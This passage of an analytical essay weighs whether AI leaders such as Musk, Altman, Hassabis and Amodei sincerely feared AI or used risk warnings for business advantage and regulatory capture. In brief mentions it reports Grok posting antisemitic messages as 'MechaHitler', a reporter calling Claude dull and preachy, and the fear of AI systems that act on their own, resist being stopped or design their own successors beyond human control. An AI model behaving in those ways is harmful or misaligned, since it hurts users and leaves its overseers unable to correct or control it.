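If the signature is weak evidence, Musk's long and consistent record of warning about AI matters more. *Elon Musk once said 'with artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon'* (Pastis, 2023) quotes his 2014 speech at MIT. In 2017 he told a meeting of US governors that AI was a fundamental risk to civilisation and asked for regulation. These warnings came long before xAI, and most of them came before ChatGPT gave anyone a commercial reason to resent OpenAI.

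Suppose that Musk's statements before March 2023 lead an observer to put the chance that he believed AI was dangerous at 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. By the method from the first section, a signature with a strong business motive behind it multiplies those odds by only 2, to 8 to 1, or about 89%. The signature adds about 9 percentage points, so almost all of the observer's confidence comes from the earlier statements.

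But Musk has both feared AI and helped build it for just as long. He was an early investor in DeepMind and a founder of OpenAI, and in May 2023 he called himself "a huge idiot" for having left OpenAI before it took off. Josh Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist, testified that Musk explained his departure at a staff meeting in February 2018. Achiam's impression was that Musk wanted to build AGI very fast because he was "very worried that someone else" would do the wrong thing with it. When Achiam objected that a race would be unsafe, Musk called him a jackass. Achiam is not a neutral witness, since he holds a stake in OpenAI worth more than $50 million, but the attitude he described would explain why Musk both signed the letter and founded xAI. A person who fears AI mostly in other people's hands may sincerely want everyone to stop, but want to be ahead if they won't.

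Tegmark has similarly defended Musk, presenting xAI as a consequence of the lack of regulation. FLI had made the same argument for the existing laboratories, whose leaders it thought would like a pause but felt competitive pressure to continue. This is a reasonable defence of competing, because a company that stops alone may only let a less careful rival take the lead. But it doesn't excuse carelessness or explain why Musk kept quiet about xAI when he signed.

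Musk's public support for SB 1047 in August 2024 supports the defence. The California bill would have made developers of the most expensive models write and follow safety plans. Several of xAI's larger rivals opposed it, and the governor vetoed it in September. The bill would have applied to xAI once its models were costly enough, so Musk's support for it is better evidence than his signature on a letter calling for a pause that exempted him in practice. Still, he only had to write a post on his own social network. A few months later, Tegmark told Davies (2024) that Musk's influence on Donald Trump could lead to more AI safety standards.

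xAI's own conduct is harder to reconcile with the letter. In July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic messages on X, the renamed Twitter, and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised, but it released its next model, Grok 4, the same week without the kind of safety report that its main competitors usually publish, and produced one only in August. At the trial, Lopatto and Robertson (2026) thought that this history might be "a bad look for the AI safety defender", and the judge allowed a limited line of questioning after Musk contrasted the motives of nonprofits and businesses. A founder who took FLI's request for audited safety protocols seriously could have started with his own company, without waiting for anyone else to agree.

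At the end of 2025 xAI also sued California over a law that requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, arguing that this would expose trade secrets. xAI was resisting a rule that applied to it, but the lawsuit does not contradict Musk's support for SB 1047, since someone can want safety plans and still object to publishing details of training data.

The explanation that best fits all this is that Musk believed the letter's warning but was unwilling to let it restrain his own company very much. He more plausibly meant the letter's diagnosis than its demand. The evidence that he schemed to stall OpenAI is thin, because it consists mainly of an advantage he probably never expected to get. His silence about X.AI is the more serious fault, because readers who didn't know about his conflict of interest couldn't discount his signature for it. Marcus replied to critics that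 most signers had nothing to do with FLI, which defends the other signers but doesn't excuse Musk's silence.

### Emad Mostaque

Emad Mostaque also signed the pause letter while running an AI company, London-based Stability AI, known for the image generator Stable Diffusion. Within weeks, in April 2023, the company released its first StableLM language models, which were far smaller than GPT-4. As with xAI, FLI's limit would have stopped larger rivals and left his company free to continue, so the suspicion about catching up applies equally to him.

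Mostaque's competing interest was easier for readers to see, though, because he was listed as the head of an already well-known company that competed with the laboratories the letter would have stopped. He also said at the time that he did not think a six-month pause was the best idea and did not agree with everything in the text.

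## Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, and the charge of regulatory capture

Musk's critics thought he wanted time to catch up with the leading laboratories. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei ran those laboratories, and their critics suspected them of wanting to hold back competitors. None of the three signed the pause letter, but all of them signed the extinction statement two months later.

### What they said about the risk and about signing

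Speaking by video at an MIT event on 13 April 2023, Altman said the pause letter was "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause" (SiliconANGLE, 2023). An earlier version of the letter had wrongly stated that OpenAI was training GPT-5, which he said it would not do for some time. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman*, he also complained that FLI had ignored safety problems in what OpenAI was building on top of GPT-4. He said he favoured caution but did not think the letter was the "optimal way" to address safety (Newsio, 2023).

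This objection is partly sound, since Altman had noticed the gap between training and deployment that also weakens Marcus's case for the pause. But if OpenAI was not training a successor, a six-month pause would have slowed it little in the short run. Meyer also pointed out that the 22-word statement Altman signed in May was hardly more nuanced.

Altman does not seem to have published his reasons for signing the 22-word statement, but he talked about the risk at a Bloomberg conference in June. He said GPT-4 was not that kind of threat, but asked, "how sure are we that GPT-9 won't be?" He thought even a small chance of a very bad outcome deserved attention. He would not stop developing AI, because he expected it to improve education and medicine and help end poverty, according to Fast Company Middle East's *Sam Altman*.

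Hassabis has given the fullest account, in interviews for Mallaby's biography *The Infinity Machine* (2026). He refused to sign the pause letter because only the signers would have stopped, nobody could have monitored them, and China would have had to stop too. He also thought a pause could make things worse, because chips would keep improving during a ten-year moratorium and a lone programmer might end up with the computing power of a data centre. That argument applies to a far longer pause than the six-month minimum FLI had proposed.

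He hesitated over the extinction statement as well, and would have liked it to include a sentence about the benefits of AI. He signed because he thought credible people should oppose the idea that there was no risk at all, which he associated with Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. If someone cited LeCun to dismiss the debate, others could then point to a list of serious people who disagreed.

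Hassabis had given a similar account of his motives in July 2023, years before the book came out, although he may have made them sound better in the meantime. He told Patel in *Inside Google's big AI shuffle* that he did not think extinction was likely and that AI was nowhere near such dangers yet. He said he had signed to point out that people should consider the possibility early, while there was time for research. When Patel asked how he reconciled this with competing for the market, he called it "a creative tension".

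Amodei said more about the danger than about signing the statement. At a conference in July 2023 he described bias and misinformation as short-term risks, and the misuse of AI in science and biology as a couple of years away. In the long term he feared systems that act on their own and that people cannot stop. *A.I. could become too independent for us to control* (Oreskovic, 2023) reports that he guessed things would go really well, but saw a risk of "maybe 10% or 20%" that they would go wrong. Things could go wrong without causing human extinction, so his figure isn't quite an estimate of the extinction risk the statement warned about. Later that month he described the same range of risks to the Senate, according to *The Future is Here*, a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring.

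Percy Liang, a Stanford computer scientist, told Roose (2023), in *Anthropic's Claude Is Competing With ChatGPT*, that a developer who believed in existential risk should stop building more advanced models. Amodei replied that researchers can study the dangers of advanced models only by building them, and that some discoveries that make models more dangerous also make them safer. He also argued that if everyone with a conscience stayed out, only people without one would build AI. Roose found this last argument weaker than the others because it depends on Anthropic's motives staying pure under commercial pressure.

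### Marketing, distraction and capture

Critics accused the signers of advertising their products, drawing attention away from present harms, and preparing rules that would shut out rivals. They often made these accusations together, but each needs different evidence.

In March, before the extinction statement, the Los Angeles Times columnist Brian Merchant accused Altman of using fear of AI as marketing. For someone in Altman's position, Merchant wrote, "apocalyptic doomsaying about the terrifying power of AI serves your marketing strategy". His newspaper quoted the line again in *Prominent AI leaders warn of 'risk of extinction' from new technology* (2023). Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* applied the same reasoning to a blog post in which Altman described the transition to superintelligence as perhaps the most important, hopeful and scary project in history. The media theorist Douglas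 Rushkoff thought the signers were bluffing, like people who shout "hold me back!", although Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same* reported his view that most of them meant well.

The claim that warnings about AI risk also advertise the product has some merit, since a product that might end the world must be powerful. Roose, who spent weeks at Anthropic, found that its obsession with safety had improved its image and its access to lawmakers. But he also found that it had made the company's chatbot, Claude, dull and preachy, which does little to promote it.

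Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, told Popular Science that the statement distracted people from biased algorithms, exploited workers and stolen data. Emily Bender made a similar complaint on the day the statement came out. Hendrycks replied that it would be reckless to ignore present harms or to care only about them. In interviews, Hassabis and Amodei both began their lists of risks with misinformation and bias, but the sentence they signed mentions only extinction. Baker and Bender could therefore be right about the statement's effect on public attention even if no signer intended it.

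Regulatory capture was the most specific accusation. The journalist Alex Kantrowitz raised it in May, recalling that Facebook had asked for regulation and then had a say when lawmakers wrote it. In October Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google Brain and once taught Altman, told The Australian Financial Review, without naming anyone, that some large companies were "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction" because they would rather not compete with open-source AI, which anyone can download and modify. Business Insider reported that he was particularly worried about licensing.

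On 29 October 2023, Yann LeCun wrote on X that Altman, Hassabis and Amodei were doing "massive corporate lobbying" and attempting regulatory capture of the AI industry, according to DailyAI. He predicted that if they succeeded, a handful of companies would control AI. LeCun had an interest too, because his employer, Meta, gave away its LLaMA models and stood to lose from restrictions on openly released models.

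Hassabis answered two days later, in an interview carried by NBC Chicago's *Google DeepMind boss hits back at Meta AI chief over 'fearmongering' claim*. He denied seeking regulatory capture and said that governments should start discussing superintelligent AI well before the danger arrived. He explained why the discussion should start early, but not why the resulting rules wouldn't favour Google. Altman had addressed that point in June, calling the accusation "intellectually dishonest". He wanted certification, outside audits and safety tests only for models above a very high threshold, and little regulation for small startups and open models below it.

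Geoffrey Hinton pointed out that he had left Google to speak freely about the threat, which did not fit the claim of a conspiracy by large companies. LeCun replied, in Business Insider's *AI's most famous leaders are in a huge fight* (2023), that Hinton and Bengio were "inadvertently" helping those who wanted to ban open research. So even LeCun did not think every signer was acting in bad faith.

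### How a safety rule can shut out rivals

Suppose a new rule costs every AI developer $5 million a year in audits, tests and lawyers. A company with revenue of $10 billion would spend 0.05% of it on compliance, while one with revenue of $20 million would spend 25%. The larger company might welcome the expense. If the rule drove out rivals that would have taken 1% of its sales, the company would keep $100 million in revenue by spending $5 million.

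If the rule exempts companies with revenue of $500 million or less, the small company pays nothing, and a company just over the threshold pays 1% of its revenue. Whether a proposal would shut out rivals therefore depends heavily on where it sets the threshold.

A revenue threshold doesn't solve the problem for open models, though. Once a company has published a model for download, it can't withdraw the copies or watch how people use them, so it could not comply with a licence that required either, however much it spent. Meta was far too big to qualify as a small business, so such an exemption would not have addressed LeCun's main concern.

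### What the three sought up to 2024

Altman's conduct in May 2023 is the best evidence for the charge of regulatory capture. Two weeks before the extinction statement came out, he told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI development above a certain level of capability and have the power to revoke licences. This was the kind of policy Ng feared, and OpenAI could have afforded it more easily than a startup. A few days later, Altman and two colleagues proposed an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), as Roose reported.

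While Altman was calling for AI regulation in general, OpenAI was trying to weaken a specific law that had already been drafted, the EU's AI Act. TIME reported in June 2023 that the company had lobbied European officials to soften the act, and had argued in 2022 that general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 should not count as high-risk in themselves. In May 2023 Altman suggested that OpenAI might leave the EU if it could not comply, though he soon backed down. The lobbying is consistent with a company wanting to influence its own rules, but less so with a plan to burden rivals, because lighter duties for general-purpose AI would have helped smaller developers too.

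In 2024 OpenAI and Google opposed SB 1047, the California safety bill that Musk supported. The bill covered only very expensive models, so an incumbent who wanted to impose costly rules on newcomers at the frontier might have supported it. Anthropic asked for amendments and then concluded that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. The three companies had no common strategy of backing strict rules.

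The extinction statement itself proposes no rule, and all three men had been concerned about the dangers of AI for years:

- In February 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI, Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He told a conference that year that AI would probably end the world, "but in the meantime, there'll be great companies", a line that Capital Brief's *AI leaders can't sell doom and expect applause* thought ill-advised if it was a joke.
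- Hassabis endorsed the Asilomar principles in 2017, years before Google had a chatbot to sell. One of them calls for planning against catastrophic or existential risks from AI.
- Amodei co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in 2016, while working at Google. The paper is about accidents with machine learning and deliberately avoids relying on extreme scenarios, so it is better evidence that he cared about safety than that he feared extinction.

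These statements make it hard to believe that the three invented the fear in 2023 to protect their products, though it could have become useful to them later.

Most heads of larger technology companies said the opposite, which counts against the marketing theory. Microsoft's Satya Nadella told WIRED in June 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about the arrival of AGI, though the company's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, signed the statement. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells most of the chips for training AI, told The New Yorker that he had never worried about the technology. Mark Zuckerberg had called fears of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid in 2016. If talk of extinction were an easy way to sell AI, these executives would have had reason to use it too. Their incentives may have differed, because a young laboratory needs investors to believe in its future, while Microsoft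 also has to reassure cautious corporate customers.

Altman may have wanted something other than money. At the Bloomberg conference he stressed that he owned no equity in OpenAI, and said that what he wanted more of was an interesting life, impact and "access to be in the conversation". He helped himself get this by signing alongside Hinton and Bengio. By November 2023 he was struggling to explain his position on regulation. He described OpenAI's message as "You've got to regulate it later", and did not want it to sound like a call to burden startups or to hand the leading companies "regulatory capture" (Mollman, 2023).

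### Altman changes course, and Anthropic faces the charge

Altman had proposed licences in 2023, but when he returned to the Senate in May 2025 he said that requiring government approval before companies release powerful AI would be "disastrous" for America's lead. He may have changed his mind about the risk or about the government, and the new administration was hostile to AI regulation. But critics can't treat both positions as proof of the same scheme, because if Altman wanted licences to protect OpenAI's lead, he gave them up when the company had more rivals than ever. A simpler explanation is that he took the position that was most useful at the time.

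In June 2025 Amodei publicly opposed a plan in Congress to block state AI laws for ten years, and Anthropic later supported SB 53, a California law that requires large developers to publish safety plans. In October David Sacks, a venture capitalist then advising the White House on AI, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and of damaging startups. Amodei replied that startups were among Anthropic's most important customers, and that the company had supported an exemption in SB 53 for developers with annual revenue under $500 million.

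The exemption is a good answer to the claim about startups, as the compliance example shows. It is less persuasive against the claim about fear, because a company can support exempting small rivals and still benefit if lawmakers consider it the most responsible of the large companies.

That same month FLI published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support for it and broad scientific consensus that it is safe. The statement had over 50,000 signatures when the Center for AI Safety's newsletter described it. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei did not sign, and neither did Musk.

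Amodei signed "Pacing the Frontier", the July 2026 statement by AI company staff about building tools to slow development. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) named OpenAI's chief scientist and a safety director at Google DeepMind among the signers, but not Altman or Hassabis, who had probably not signed when it came out. The signers were especially worried about AI systems that design their own successors faster than people can understand or control them. They did not ask any company to slow down now. As with the extinction statement, a laboratory head would give up little by signing, though the signers did ask for a way to make slowing down possible.

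### Three proposals for regulation in 2026

By mid-July 2026 all three men had published plans for regulating the most advanced models. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* compared them. Amodei wanted a federal agency, like the one that regulates aviation, with the power from the first day to block a model's release. Altman again took the IAEA as his model and proposed a US-led international forum that would certify countries and companies. Hassabis preferred a standards body modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded body that polices American stockbrokers under federal oversight.

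The AI watchdog Hassabis proposed would start with voluntary tests up to 30 days before a model's release, and formal rules could follow once the tests had proved reliable, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Semafor's *DeepMind's Hassabis emerges as unifying voice for the AI industry* (2026) presented Hassabis as less divisive than Altman, whom critics call a mercenary, or Amodei, whom they accuse of spreading fear.

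Axios also reported a renewed fear of regulatory capture, because the leading companies already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to handle complicated certification. Hassabis would exempt below-frontier models built by startups and universities, which The Decoder thought sidestepped the accusation. That holds for a small company that stays small, but a newcomer that wants to build a frontier model, or anyone who wants to publish one openly, would still face the full cost of certification. Even with an exemption, the largest laboratories may gain influence over the standards if they pay for the body that tests their models.

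The companies also had an ordinary reason to want clear rules. The US government had already restricted models from Anthropic and OpenAI that summer without a settled procedure, so without a new regulator they could realistically expect more improvised intervention. Amodei's plan is the hardest to explain as self-protection, because the agency he proposed could have blocked Anthropic's next model. Altman remained warier of control and, according to TechRadar, criticised people so nervous about AI that they would "trade off a lot of liberty for safety".

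Fortune (2026) noted that Altman and Amodei had softened their warnings about lost jobs as their companies prepared to sell shares to the public. The timing suggests that alarm was no longer good marketing. It may have been more useful in 2023, when the laboratories were trying to attract a few bold investors and were not yet unpopular with the public.

### Anthropic's delayed training run

An action that harms the actor's own commercial interest is better evidence of belief than a signature or a proposal. Anthropic may have taken such an action before the extinction statement existed. According to Roose's account of the company, Anthropic built a version of Claude in 2022, months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and held it back because employees feared misuse. It gave up the chance to be first in what became an enormous market, though nobody there could have known how large it would be.

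In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, to January, so that it could improve security and alignment (making AI systems act as people intend). He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Smaller-scale research continues.

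If Anthropic keeps to this, it will give rivals time and forgo some sales. Signing the 2023 letters required no laboratory head to do either. But the sacrifice is hard to measure from outside, because Anthropic may have needed some of those weeks anyway, and a reputation for restraint is valuable to a company that markets itself on safety and is about to sell shares.

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, estimated in December 2026 that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, about 6% of the delay's length. The estimate is little evidence of whether Amodei is sincere, because it measures how much the delay improves safety rather than how much Anthropic gives up. A company can make a real sacrifice and achieve almost nothing because its competitors carry on, as Hassabis had said would happen if only the signers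 of the pause letter stopped.
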